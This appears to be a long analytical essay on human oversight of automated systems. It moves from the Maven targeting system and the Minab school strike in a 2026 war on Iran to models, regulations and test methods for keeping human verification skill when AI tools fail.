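The largest test of fast military software so far is the US-Israeli war on Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. US forces used Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines satellite images, radar and other intelligence in one program that personnel can use to choose targets and plan strikes. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, explains that Maven can suggest targets, help rank them and recommend weapons. Maven also used language models such as Anthropic's Claude to scan and summarise documents.

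In the first 24 hours, Maven helped the United States strike more than 1,000 targets, which CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* describes as ten times what was possible before the system existed. O'Connor's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) puts the total after a month at 13,000.

On the first day, a strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School in the southern city of Minab. O'Connor reports that it killed 156 civilians, including 120 children. A UN mission reported 157 deaths, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), and Iranian state media reported 182. The deaths and the heavy use of Maven in the campaign are well established, but it is unclear how much Maven contributed to this strike.

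Most of what the public knows about the cause comes from officials who spoke to journalists, usually anonymously. In March, The New York Times (2026) reported that a preliminary military investigation had found the United States responsible. The school building had once been part of a neighbouring military base but was fenced off from it between 2013 and 2016. The Defense Intelligence Agency still labelled the building a military target in the data it gave Central Command, the headquarters running the war.

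Later reports described missed chances to correct the label. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, summarising a Los Angeles Times investigation, says an analyst had noticed changes at the site years earlier. The people choosing targets never saw the analyst's note because the two computer systems weren't connected. In September, International Business Times UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026) described an unreleased Pentagon review that reportedly blamed outdated intelligence, cuts to staff who work to prevent civilian harm, and reliance on Maven.

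Press accounts disagree about the software's role. Albergotti's sources said in March that people were to blame. They said that analysts had built the target list over decades and that reviewers normally check each target again in the last day or two before a strike. The sources also argued that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, since comparing old and new satellite images, or just searching the internet, could have revealed the school. EconoTimes, however, cites a later Bloomberg report that Maven recommended the site as a target.

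Both accounts could be right. If the database labelled the school as part of a base, software using that data could recommend the school as a target even if it calculated correctly. The original error would then be human, and the software would have repeated it. Time pressure may also explain less than it seems to, because the wrong label had been there for years and the military could have corrected it long before the war.

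Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had in the strike, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (June 2026). The New York Times reported that Claude does not directly create targets, while The Decoder says Claude suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. David Petraeus, a retired general, told a conference in October that he believed a human had made the final decision. Even if a human did, that would not show how much time the person had or what they looked at.

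Investigators gave Central Command the findings of the Pentagon's inquiry into the Iran school strike in April, according to CNN reporting carried by Egypt Independent. In May, the head of Central Command told lawmakers that the inquiry was "coming to an end" (Bloomberg Government, *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says*, 2026). In July, lawmakers demanded that the Pentagon release the findings (Stewart and Ali, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, 2026). In October, *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (DeCamp, 2026) cited a Bloomberg report that officials meant to withhold the findings until after the November elections. The Pentagon still had not published them by 26 November, more than three weeks after the vote.

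There is separate evidence that Maven can be brittle. Air Force Times cites Pentagon data, published by Bloomberg in 2024, in which the system correctly identified about 60% of objects, compared with 84% for human analysts. In conditions such as bad weather, its accuracy fell below 30%. These figures may be out of date because the system has kept changing. They also concern recognising objects in images, and nobody has shown that a recognition error led to the Minab strike.

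### Ten times as many targets

A thousand targets in a day is an average of one every 86 seconds. That average doesn't show how long each target was reviewed, because many people worked at once and the military had prepared many of the targets in advance. But Steven Feldstein, a former US official now at the Carnegie Endowment, told O'Connor that operators have very little time to review the intelligence behind each target, and that mistakes will follow.

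The number of mistakes can grow much faster than the number of targets. Suppose a headquarters has 50 hours of reviewers' time, and 1% of the sites on its target list are civilian sites listed by mistake. Reviewers catch 90% of these errors when they spend 30 minutes on each site, but only 30% when they spend three minutes. Increasing the list from 100 sites to 1,000 would therefore raise the expected number of missed errors from 0.1 to 7.

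| | Review time per site | Civilian sites on the list | Civilian sites struck |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 targets | 30 minutes | 1 | 0.1 |
| 1,000 targets, same reviewers | 3 minutes | 10 | 7 |
| 1,000 targets, ten times the reviewers | 30 minutes | 10 | 1 |

With the same reviewers, ten times as many targets lead to 70 times as many wrong strikes. Wrong strikes rise faster than targets because the reviewers have less time for each one, even though the software and the list are as accurate as before. Hiring ten times as many reviewers brings the increase back to tenfold, but armed forces often adopt this software partly to use fewer people. Kahn and colleagues describe an Army unit that used Maven with 20 people and matched the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that needed more than 2,000. Many of those 2,000 did work that software can do well, but some were presumably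 also in a position to notice that a target looked wrong.

The table leaves out a military benefit of striking more targets. Hitting launchers and command posts before the enemy can use them may save many lives, including civilian ones. But the benefit has limits. O'Connor writes that by July the head of Central Command had reportedly told officials that the target list was mostly exhausted. The war was still going on in November. Feldstein thinks leaders have confused speed and scale with victory.

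Software could also help with the checking. Albergotti reports that the military already had computer vision tools that compare satellite images for changes, but reviewers would normally request a comparison only after noticing something odd. It is unclear whether anyone requested one for Minab. Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the US government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that armed forces rarely ask for such features in their AI tools and so don't get them.

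Suppose the headquarters in the example ran an image comparison on all 1,000 sites, and it flagged 100 of them, including eight of the ten civilian ones. Reviewers could spend their 50 hours on the flagged sites, at 30 minutes each, and would catch about seven of the eight. About three civilian sites would still be struck, compared with seven when reviewers gave every site three minutes. But no person would have looked at two of those three, because the software had classified them as unchanged.

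## How much skill must an organisation keep for the day the tool fails?

If the image-comparison software in that example stopped working, reviewers would have to recognise civilian sites without it. An organisation's reserve of skill is how well its people can still do the work unaided when a tool fails. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) models how large a reserve an organisation will choose to keep and how large a one it needs. In the model, a better tool can lead an organisation to keep a smaller reserve, even if its managers foresee that skills will decline and bear the full loss from every mistake.

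### Better tools, smaller reserves

The model concerns people who check work for one kind of error, such as a fault in a software update, with help from an automated checker. They have three sources of evidence: what someone without specialist training would notice (*b*), their own specialist skill (*K*) and the checker (*G*). These add up:

*D* = *b* + *K* + *G*

The square root of *D* measures how different faulty and sound work look, in standard deviations. The organisation accepts false alarms on 5% of sound work, so it flags anything that looks at least 1.645 standard deviations more suspicious than average sound work. The share of errors it catches is then

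detection = Φ(√*D* − 1.645)

where Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *x*.

An extra unit of skill always adds the same amount to *D*, but it catches fewer additional errors when *D* is already large. Gan and Gan set *b* at 0.25, and they set *G* at 2.25 for the weakest of three checkers and 16 for the best. With those values, raising *K* from 2 to 3 has very different effects:

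| Checker | Errors caught at *K* = 2 | Errors caught at *K* = 3 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, because it has failed | 44.2% | 56.3% | 12 points |
| Weakest | 68.3% | 75.8% | 7.5 points |
| Best | 99.57% | 99.70% | 0.13 points |

The same training helps people catch 12 more of every 100 errors when the checker is down, but only about one more of every 800 when the best checker is working.

Skill also costs money to maintain. In the simulation, 15% of it fades each period. To replace it, the organisation can have people practise by doing some routine work by hand, which is slower, or pay for separate training. It chooses the mix that minimises the total cost of practice, training and missed errors. With the best checker, practice prevents too few errors to justify its cost, so the organisation stops it and keeps only a little cheap training.

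| Checker | Routine work kept for practice | Errors caught while it works | When it first fails | Five periods later | Ten periods later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest | 100% | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.1% | 77.8% |
| Middle | 31% | 91.1% | 50.0% | 69.7% | 74.6% |
| Best | 0% | 99.3% | 21.5% | 62.6% | 71.5% |

When the best checker fails after working for a long time, its users miss 78.5% of errors, not much better than the 87.4% that people with no specialist training would miss. They start retraining immediately, so most of the gap closes within ten periods.

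This choice can be reasonable. Over the long run, outages included, the organisation with the best checker misses 8.8% of errors, while the one with the weakest misses 15.0%. The choice looks worse if errors are more common or more harmful during outages, for instance when a system change both disables the checker and introduces faults. It also looks worse if other people bear most of the harm. With the middle checker, an organisation that bears only 30% of the harm keeps so little skill that it catches 23% of errors when the checker first fails, instead of 50%.

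Gan and Gan chose these numbers for illustration rather than estimating them from a real organisation. Their checkers are down a fifth of the time, in outages that last about eight periods on average. A hospital or airline would probably not buy a tool that unreliable. But if outages were rarer, a cost-minimising organisation would keep even less skill, because it would expect to need it less often.

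### When the result fails

A better checker reduces the value of skill only if it does some of the work that skilled people do. Some tools make specialists more useful, for example by drawing attention to a spot that only a specialist can interpret. In the model, this can happen when the organisation tolerates false alarms on less than about 2.3% of sound work and the checker catches fewer than half of the errors. Once the checker can catch half of the errors without specialist help, further improvement reduces the investment in skill.

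Another assumption of the model is that skill fades without practice. Gan and Gan cite research that mental skills fade faster than physical ones, which fits the findings on pilots. In medicine, it is unclear from the colonoscopy studies whether AI has caused a loss of skill. Even if it has, training may be able to replace routine practice. Simulation with deliberate practice has taught some medical skills better than traditional clinical training. An organisation that used such training could automate most routine work and still keep its reserve, if the simulated cases were varied enough.

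Another assumption is that people make full use of both the checker's evidence and their own, but the experiments on automation bias suggest they do not. If reviewers simply accept a working checker's output, their skill adds even less in normal running, and a manager who looks only at everyday results has less reason to pay for it.

Skill alone may not be enough to take over from a failed tool. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, describe taking over from a failed system as the least demanding form of effective oversight, but note that even this requires awareness of the current situation. Bainbridge made the same point about plant operators who had to take over suddenly. Gan and Gan leave this awareness out of their model. They also assume that people know the checker has failed, so their reserve offers no protection during a silent failure until someone notices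 it.

### How large a reserve?

A manager who wants a minimum standard during outages can work out the reserve without knowing how often outages happen. The manager chooses the share of errors that people must catch unaided, and the formula above gives the skill required. Call that amount 1. In Gan and Gan's example, 10% of skill fades each period, and training that starts when the tool fails takes four periods to have any effect. An organisation that starts with exactly 1 has too little after the first period:

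1 → 0.90 → 0.81 → 0.729

To have 1 left for the fourth decision, it must start with 1/0.9³ = 1.372, or 37% more than the standard itself requires. In general, if a share *q* of skill survives each period and training takes *L* periods to count,

starting skill = required skill / *q*^(*L* − 1)

The skill an organisation must start with is sensitive to both how long training takes and how fast skill fades. If training took eight periods, the organisation would have to start with a skill level of 2.09. If only 5% of skill faded each period, 1.17 would be enough for a four-period wait. A class already under way that adds 0.2 in time for the third decision would lower the starting requirement from 1.372 to 1.125.

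The calculation assumes that people don't regain skill by doing the work during the outage. They would probably regain some, so 1.372 is somewhat cautious. But training that starts after the tool fails can't protect the patients or passengers who depend on the first few decisions.

Keeping a reserve of skill need not cancel out the benefit of a better checker. Gan and Gan calculated the cost of requiring every organisation to be able to catch at least half of the errors during an outage. The two organisations with weaker checkers already met this standard. The one with the best checker had to spend about 15% more, but its total cost was still a third lower than with the middle checker. On these numbers, a manager should buy the best checker and pay for the reserve. Stricter standards are much more expensive. To catch 90% of errors unaided, the organisation with the middle checker would need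 3.4 times as much skill as it keeps.

### The CrowdStrike outage

On 19 July 2024, the cybersecurity company CrowdStrike sent a faulty software update to millions of Windows computers, and they crashed. The cause was an ordinary programming error, not a failure of machine learning. But a machine-learning tool can't run on a computer that won't start, and a hospital can lose many such tools at once.

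In *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage*, Tully, Rao and colleagues (2025) checked over the internet whether hospital systems responded. They detected disruptions at 759 of 2,232 US hospitals, or 34%. Of the 1,098 services that went down, 239 related directly to patient care, including software for viewing scans and monitoring unborn babies. About 58% of hospital services recovered within six hours, but about 8% were out for more than 48 hours. The researchers couldn't see inside the hospitals, so they don't know how far staff worked around the problem or whether any patients were harmed.

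*Resilience in the Face of Disruption* (Dennis, Evans and colleagues, 2025) describes how a faulty CrowdStrike update affected ECU Health, a system of nine hospitals in North Carolina. It reports 8,647 crashes across about 14,500 devices. CrowdStrike corrected the update within 78 minutes, and restarting fixed most of the machines, but technicians had to repair 729 by hand. The hospitals kept treating patients with little disruption. ECU had recently given clinical staff mobile phones, many of which still worked, so nurses could keep giving medication when nearby computers were down.

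ECU was also fortunate that the update arrived just after midnight, when few people were using the system, and that enough servers survived to keep the electronic records running. The account comes from within the organisation, but it includes the fact that ECU's technology leaders didn't hear about the problem for hours. The phones gave staff another route to information they normally used, so the episode is better evidence for the value of a backup route than for clinicians' ability to work without software.

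If a period in the retraining calculation is a month, almost no skill fades during a six-hour outage and no new training finishes. The hospital therefore needs only the basic requirement of 1, but it needs it immediately. The extra 37% matters when a tool is gone for months, perhaps because its maker withdraws it or a hospital finds that it does not work on a new disease.

### Practice rules

Some industries already require people to practise. Gan and Gan summarise the American rules for nuclear reactor operators, who must work at least seven 8-hour shifts or five 12-hour shifts every quarter to keep their licences active. Operators who fall short must complete 40 hours of supervised work before they return. Every operator also takes an annual operating test and practises certain abnormal events each year, in a simulator where necessary. The simulator sessions matter because an operator could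 work every required shift without meeting an emergency.

American airline pilots must have made at least three take-offs and landings in the same type of aircraft within the past 90 days. The rule stops them from going straight back to passenger flights after months away, but three landings give little practice at the mental work that pilots in the simulator study found hardest.

In January 2013, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) encouraged airlines to include manual flying in both training and regular flights, because it had seen more handling errors. In 2016, however, the Department of Transportation's Inspector General found that the FAA had no process for ensuring that pilots stayed proficient at manual flying, and was poorly placed to find out how often they flew manually. Nobody could therefore tell whether the advice had worked. Airlines can also easily postpone voluntary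 practice, because using the autopilot is usually simpler.

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively and stay aware of automation bias. Overseers must also be able to interpret, override and disregard the system's outputs, according to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026). Article 26 requires organisations using these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. But Gan and Gan point out that the Act doesn't specify how those people should stay competent once AI does the routine work, or how to check that they could work without it. For example, a well-qualified doctor appointed to oversee a hospital's AI tool might then go five years without working unaided.

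These duties don't apply yet. All of the Act's rules were originally due to apply by August 2027, but the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed the high-risk rules, partly because the technical standards were late. The change took effect on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Articles 14 and 26 will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, such as medical devices.

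The European Union will apply the Act to high-risk systems put on the market before the relevant date only if their design later changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A private hospital could therefore go on using an older tool without these oversight duties. The amendment also weakened a general duty on staff training, so organisations no longer have to ensure that their staff understand AI well enough and need only take measures to support that understanding.

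Diaz (2026), in *Hospitals face a new AI dilemma*, reports that hospitals are introducing their own safeguards to preserve physicians' skills and independent judgement. Dyrda (2026), in *The AI blind spot reckoning in academic medicine*, reports that Banner Health, an American hospital system, reviews every AI tool before trainees can use it. At the meeting Tanner covered, Eric Poon of Duke Health said that part of the job is deciding which skills clinicians need to retain. Reviews before adoption can keep out an unsuitable tool, but they can't show how well doctors would work without an approved tool after using it for two years.

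A bank's research laboratory has proposed a more formal review. In *When Not to Automate*, Rodríguez Arias, Chouliaras and de la Chica (2026) score each role from 0 to 1 on four risks, including lost resilience, and keep the human role if the score for lost resilience reaches 0.70. In their example, a loan-approval role with no manual fallback scores about 0.61, so this test would allow automation, although other tests may still require human supervision. The score averages several factors, and the bank in the example can tolerate a 24-hour outage. On a hospital ward, having no fallback would probably be reason enough not to automate, whatever the average.

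The reactor rules may be the best model for hospitals. Gan and Gan suggest copying three parts of them: a minimum amount of unaided checking, a regular unaided test and a supervised return for anyone who falls short. They would base the minimum on the share of errors people need to catch instead of hours worked. Mitchell and colleagues recommend rotating the people who oversee AI and training them to recognise fatigue, but they didn't test either measure.

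Practising without AI on real patients can harm them. If AI raises a clinic's adenoma detection rate by 8 percentage points, as it did in the pooled colonoscopy trials, switching it off for one colonoscopy in ten would mean doctors find adenomas in about 8 fewer patients per 1,000. Practising on recorded cases avoids this harm, although watching a recording doesn't teach a doctor to move the camera. When reading scans, a radiologist can give an opinion before seeing the tool's, so the patient still benefits from both.

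### Alternatives to a reserve

A second tool can reduce the human skill needed. If the organisation with the best checker in the simulation also had a backup as good as the weakest checker, it would catch about 53% of errors when the main checker failed, instead of 21.5%. A backup doesn't get worse through lack of practice, and it may cost less than training.

A backup has to keep working when the main tool fails. Rodríguez Arias and colleagues warn that AI systems tend to fail together in unfamiliar conditions, as two sepsis models might with a new disease. Even completely different programs will fail together if they run on the same computers and those computers crash. A paper chart or a simple temperature rule is much less accurate than a good learning system, but it is less likely to fail at the same moment. A backup also makes human skill less valuable during an outage, so an organisation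 trying to minimise costs would probably keep less of that skill.

During an outage, people can also catch more errors by working more slowly and sending anything slightly suspicious for further checks. In Gan and Gan's simulation, accepting false alarms on 20% of sound work instead of 5% raises detection from 21.5% to 50.6% with no additional skill. If 1,000 items include 20 errors, the more cautious reviewers catch about ten errors instead of four, but they also raise 196 false alarms instead of 49, or about 25 extra false alarms for each additional error caught. Someone must then tell the real errors from the false alarms, so the approach works best when there is a reliable follow-up test and time to use it.

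The most cautious option when a tool fails is to stop work. During the CrowdStrike outage, some large hospitals cancelled planned surgery. *The AI 'kill switch' is becoming a design requirement at health systems* (Bruce, 2026) reports that health systems now design an AI tool's off-switch before they launch it. An off-switch is sensible, but switching off an early-warning model doesn't stop patients from deteriorating. Unless the hospital can also send new patients elsewhere, its nurses have to do the monitoring themselves, with whatever skill they have kept.

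An organisation that can postpone its work, like the colonoscopy clinic, needs little reserve for a short outage. An emergency scan can perhaps wait an hour for a radiologist at another hospital, if that hospital's systems are working. When the work can't wait at all, the organisation needs people already there who have kept in practice, or a backup that is already running.

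## How can gains in resilience and new brittleness be measured?

An organisation that plans to fall back on its people when a tool fails needs to know how well they work without it. Ordinary records rarely show this because the tool is nearly always on and most cases are familiar. Testers therefore have to create the conditions they want to study. They can give people misleading advice, take the tool away, follow an operation through a disruption, or assess the tool before anyone relies on it.

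### Joint Activity Testing

The Ohio State researchers behind the experiment with nurses began developing Joint Activity Testing in 2020. Morey and Rayo, in *Joint Activity Testing (JAT)*, describe it as a way to evaluate how people and a machine perform together as the challenge increases. A test runs roughly as follows:

1. The testers choose a task and a way to score it, such as spotting patients who will soon need emergency care.
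2. They assemble cases that run from easy to very hard. On a ward, a case might be harder because the symptoms are subtle, the readings conflict or several patients deteriorate at once.
3. At each level of difficulty, they include cases in which the tool's output is good, middling and misleading.
4. People work through the cases with and without the tool.
5. The testers report the results for each condition separately.

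A test has to vary the difficulty of cases and the quality of the advice independently, because people and tools struggle with different cases. In the nursing experiment, the algorithm did badly on some patients whom unaided nurses found easy. A test that paired misleading advice only with hard cases would miss such patients.

The hypothetical results below leave out middling advice for simplicity. Each figure is the share of problems that people catch, and each difficulty level has the same number of cases.

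| Cases | People alone | With right advice | With misleading advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 95% | 98% | 60% |
| Moderate | 80% | 92% | 25% |
| Hard | 65% | 80% | 5% |
| All | 80% | 90% | 30% |

If 5% of the tool's advice is misleading, people using it catch 0.95 × 90% + 0.05 × 30% = 87% of problems, compared with 80% when they work alone. A manager who saw only these averages would buy the tool without learning that the catch rate falls to 30% when the advice is misleading. If a new disease made 20% of the advice misleading, people using the tool would catch 78% of problems, slightly fewer than without it.

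A random sample of ordinary cases is a poor way to detect a collapse in performance when advice is misleading, because few of the cases include such advice. Among 200 ordinary cases, about ten would come with misleading advice. If people caught three of the ten, the true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 11% to 60%. With 100 misleading cases and 30 caught, the range narrows to between 22% and 40%. Testers should therefore include far more misleading advice than people would normally meet, and use its real frequency only when calculating average performance.

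Ohio State University's *Joint Activity Testing (JAT)* plots results on Joint Performance Graphs, which relate performance to difficulty and show how people trade accuracy against efficiency. A steep drop indicates brittleness. In the table, unaided detection falls by 15 percentage points with each step up in difficulty. With misleading advice, it falls by 35 points between easy and moderate cases and by another 20 between moderate and hard ones.

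Morey and Rayo also designed the method to help predict what will happen in untested situations, which would be useful because no test can include every surprise. But brittleness is a sudden departure from the trend, so a curve drawn through milder cases may not predict it. For example, extending a straight line through the unaided results would give 50% at the next level of difficulty, but the real figure could be 10%.

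People may score low after seeing misleading advice because it misled them or because the cases were hard. *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (Liu, 2026) separates these explanations by recording people's answers before and after they see the advice. Suppose that, on cases where the tool is wrong, people get 70% right before seeing its advice and 40% after. The advice has lowered their accuracy by 30 percentage points. If they had started at 45%, the same final score would mostly reflect hard cases.

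Liu reanalysed five public studies with 1,074 participants in total. Misleading advice reduced the performance of both non-experts judging art and dermatology professionals. In the art task, people who were less affected by wrong advice tended to do worse when the advice was right, so a tester who reported only how people did with wrong advice could mistake general stubbornness for resilience.

People who record their own answer before seeing the tool's advice may rely on the tool less afterwards. This kind of test could therefore understate overreliance at a hospital whose software shows its advice immediately. Comparing separate groups with and without the tool avoids this problem but takes more participants.

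Joint Activity Testing is slower and more expensive than running an algorithm on stored data. The nursing experiment had 462 participants, but most of the laboratory's projects have had 20 to 30, according to Ohio State University. Adding participants doesn't make up for having few cases. If 400 nurses all review the same ten patients, the testers learn much more about those patients than about any others.

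In AI Frontiers, Morey, Rayo and Woods write that testing people and AI together is currently the only reliable way to predict real-world effects. They developed the method and have an interest in it, but Singh (2025) gives a reason to agree. In that work on test and evaluation, changing only how the human was involved significantly changed the results, although the technology performed exactly as before. A test of the algorithm alone would have scored every arrangement the same. A hospital therefore can't assume a test result still applies after it changes who sees an alert or what they do about it.

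The Ohio State researchers also warn against treating test results as a list of bugs to fix. If a developer fixes the failed cases and repeats the test, the score will improve even if the tool is just as fragile elsewhere. They would rather use the results to help people recognise and recover from failures, including ones the test missed.

### Withdrawal tests

A short test can't show how years of using a tool affect people's skills, so testers have to measure unaided performance before the tool arrives, at intervals while people are using it, and after a long period of use or once it has been removed. While the tool is in use, they should also test people with it to find out what it adds. A comparison group that never gets the tool helps rule out other causes, such as a change in training.

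The patients in the colonoscopy studies may have differed from one period to the next, which made the results hard to interpret. Using recorded cases with known answers avoids this problem. It also avoids withholding a useful tool from real patients.

The share of problems that people catch isn't enough to measure skill. Somebody who flags everything will catch every problem. Researchers therefore use the sensitivity index, *d*′ (pronounced "d-prime"), which takes false alarms into account:

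*d*′ = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate)

The hit rate is the share of faulty cases a person flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of sound cases they flag. The function *z* converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. Half of the curve lies below the middle, so *z*(0.50) = 0, and 5% lies more than 1.645 standard deviations below it, so *z*(0.05) = −1.645.

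Gan and Gan work through two results at a 5% false-alarm rate. An organisation whose people catch 50.0% of errors without their automated checker has

*d*′ = 0 − (−1.645) = 1.645

With the checker they catch 91.1%, and *z* is then about 1.348, so

*d*′ = 1.348 + 1.645 = 2.993

Suppose the same people, working unaided, later caught 64% of errors but raised false alarms on 10% of sound cases. Their *d*′ would be 1.640, almost the same as before. They would have become more willing to flag cases but no better at telling faulty ones from sound ones.

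In Gan and Gan's model, the squared *d*′ values of independent sources of evidence add up. The squared score is 2.71 unaided and 8.96 with the checker, so the checker adds 6.25. Testers can also score the checker alone on the same cases. If it scores 2.5, which is 6.25 when squared, people are making full use of it.

If the checker scores 2.5 alone but people using it reach only 2.6 instead of 2.993, they would catch 83% of errors instead of 91% at the same false-alarm rate. They may be deferring to the checker and neglecting their own evidence, or they and the checker may be using the same clues. The shortfall gives a manager reason to investigate the combination, but it doesn't show which explanation is right. A checker that reports only pass or fail can also cause a shortfall because its output is so coarse.

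Regularly scoring the checker on fresh cases can also expose a silent failure. If its *d*′ drops from 2.5 to 1.5 on recent work, its judgments have become less informative, even if it still runs normally and nobody has complained.

#### Planted errors and sample sizes

Real errors are often too rare for these tests. If one item in 200 is faulty, a tester needs about 20,000 items to collect 100 errors. Testers can instead plant known errors in work they have otherwise verified. Software engineers do this to check their tests, and reactor operators face simulated faults for much the same reason.

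Tests with planted errors measure only how well people find the kinds of error the testers thought of. Planted errors may also be more obvious than real ones, and people who know that a test contains many errors will probably look harder than usual. Test cases should resemble what people would face when the tool fails. For example, if the tool fails because of a new disease, a test built from last year's patients will overstate how well people will cope.

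The tests have to be surprisingly large. If a person catches half of the errors at a 5% false-alarm rate, a test with 100 faulty and 100 sound cases measures their *d*′ with a standard error of about 0.25. Most of the uncertainty comes from the sound cases. The expected number of false alarms is five, and if the person happened to raise only three, their measured *d*′ would rise from 1.645 to 1.88. Increasing the sound cases to 400 reduces the standard error to 0.16.

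Comparing two tests adds the uncertainty of both. With 200 cases in each test, one person's *d*′ would have to change by about 0.7 for chance to be an unlikely explanation. That change is equivalent to detection falling from 50% to 24%. A single person's results can therefore show a sharp drop in skill but not a gradual decline.

Pooling people's results makes much smaller losses of skill detectable. If 20 people took both tests and all lost about the same amount of skill, their average could reveal a drop in *d*′ of about 0.15, equivalent to detection falling from 50% to 44%. But if they all read the same two sets of cases in the same order, and the second set was harder, everyone would appear to have lost skill. Testers can correct for this by having half the group read the sets in the opposite order.

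At three minutes a case, 200 cases take ten hours, so testing 20 people twice takes 400 hours of staff time. A small clinic may not have that much time to spare, though several clinics could share the cases and combine their results.

Managers can also use repeated tests to estimate *q*, the share of skill that survives each period, which they need to work out how large a reserve to hold. Suppose skill above the level of an untrained person, in units of *d*′ squared, falls from 2.46 to 1.28 over four periods without practice. Then *q*⁴ is 0.52 and *q* is 0.85, so 15% of the remaining skill fades each period. The loss in the first period is only 0.37, less than half the standard error of a 200-case test, which is about 0.8 in these units. Testers therefore need to leave long gaps between tests, test several people, and record how much each person actually practised.

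Luck can make skill seem to fade faster than it does, through regression to the mean, which may also have affected the Polish colonoscopy figures. Gan and Gan suggest splitting each test in half and using the score on one half to correct for luck in the other.

*Human Resilience in the AI Era* (Liu, Schwarzenbach and Shi, 2025) recommends occasional unaided tasks, especially for less experienced workers, to find out whether AI is helping them learn or masking a loss of skill. Such tasks are easier to fit into normal work than a 200-case test, but a handful of them can't measure a small change.

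A withdrawal test also leaves out much of what happens when a tool really fails. People in the test know that the tool is off, usually have time, and start with a complete description of the case. A nurse who has to take over from failed software in the middle of a shift may know little about the patients it was monitoring. The index measures whether people reach the right answer, so testers should also record how long they take, because recognising sepsis after an hour is much less useful than recognising it after five minutes.

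### Recovery curves

Staff who do well on recorded cases may still struggle to keep a hospital running through an outage. A recovery curve measures how well an operation copes with a disruption by plotting its performance before, during and after the event, as a share of its normal level. Three numbers summarise the curve: how far performance falls (depth), how long it takes to return to normal (duration), and the area between the curve and the normal level (total loss).

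Suppose performance drops at once and then recovers in a straight line. The lost area is a triangle, so

total loss = ½ × depth × duration

In one hypothetical outage, performance falls to 60% of normal and takes ten hours to recover. The loss is ½ × 0.4 × 10 = 2 hours of normal work. In another, performance falls to 40% but recovers in four hours, so the loss is ½ × 0.6 × 4 = 1.2 hours of normal work.

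| | Lowest performance | Duration | Total loss | Time below 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long outage | 60% | 10 hours | 2 hours' work | None |
| Deep outage | 40% | 4 hours | 1.2 hours' work | 40 minutes |

A clinic that can reschedule its patients would prefer the deep outage, because it would lose less work. But suppose a ward can postpone routine tasks until performance falls below 50%, after which it has to leave emergencies waiting. The deep outage is much worse for that ward, a difference that a single resilience score would not show.

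Such a score also depends on the observation period, because Liu's measure averages the loss over a period the tester chooses. Over ten hours, the long outage has an average loss of 20% and the deep one 12%. If the tester measured the deep outage over only its four hours, its average loss would be 30%, and it would seem worse than the long one. Liu therefore asks testers to report each result with the task, the normal level of performance, the disruption, the observation period, and measures of how people responded, such as how often they followed the tool.

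When losses are reported as percentages, the choice of normal level can make a useful tool look harmful. Suppose a laboratory processes 100 samples an hour by hand and 130 with a learning system, and a disruption cuts output to 80 either way. The laboratory loses 38% of its output with the tool and 20% without it, even though the disrupted output is the same. Testers should report actual output beside the percentages, particularly when they want to know whether a tool has made an operation more brittle.

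Liu's measure doesn't count performance above normal. This suits work that can't be postponed, but it overstates the loss when a radiology department clears its backlog the next day, unless a delayed scan harmed somebody.

One of the studies Liu reanalysed was a chess experiment in which the AI's help got worse partway through. Players' performance fell sharply and then partly recovered as they adapted. They had only ten trials after the change, so the data can't show whether they would have recovered completely. Chess players also work alone and risk nobody's safety, so the experiment is more useful for illustrating the method than for predicting how a hospital would recover.

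Real disruptions provide more realistic curves, but they are rare and can't be scheduled. Researchers can also easily record the wrong thing. After the CrowdStrike outage, for example, they could time when hospitals' online services returned but not when patient care recovered.

Liu and colleagues recommend that organisations practise both for periods when the AI tool is unavailable and for periods when its output is degraded. The easier exercise is to announce an outage and time how long staff take to restore normal service. Degraded output is a harder test because staff first have to notice it, so the exercise should also record how long that takes. This second exercise is safest in a simulator, where nobody can act on a false reading for a real patient.

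#### Stress-strain plots

A recovery curve describes the response to a single disruption. It can't show how close the operation came to breaking down, or what a slightly larger disruption would have done. David Woods and John Wreathall tried to measure this by adapting an engineering test that pulls on a metal bar and plots the force against how far the bar stretches. *Fundamental*, a post on the web engineering blog Kitchen Soap, quotes their chapter at length.

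In their version, the vertical axis is the demand on an organisation and the horizontal axis is how far the organisation stretches to meet it. At first it stretches evenly as demand grows, using the staff, training and procedures it planned for. Beyond a certain demand, in what Woods and Wreathall call the extra region, gaps appear, and people have to fill them with extra work, borrowed resources and new tactics. If demand keeps growing, the organisation uses up its ability to adapt and reaches a failure point, suddenly if it is brittle.

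Suppose an emergency department can treat 12 patients an hour with its planned staff and rooms. It can reach 16 before it fails by calling in staff and opening another room. The department then buys a tool that speeds up triage, and managers cut the on-call list.

| | Copes as planned up to | Fails above | Extra region |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the tool | 12 patients an hour | 16 patients an hour | 4 |
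| With the tool and fewer staff on call | 15 patients an hour | 16 patients an hour | 1 |

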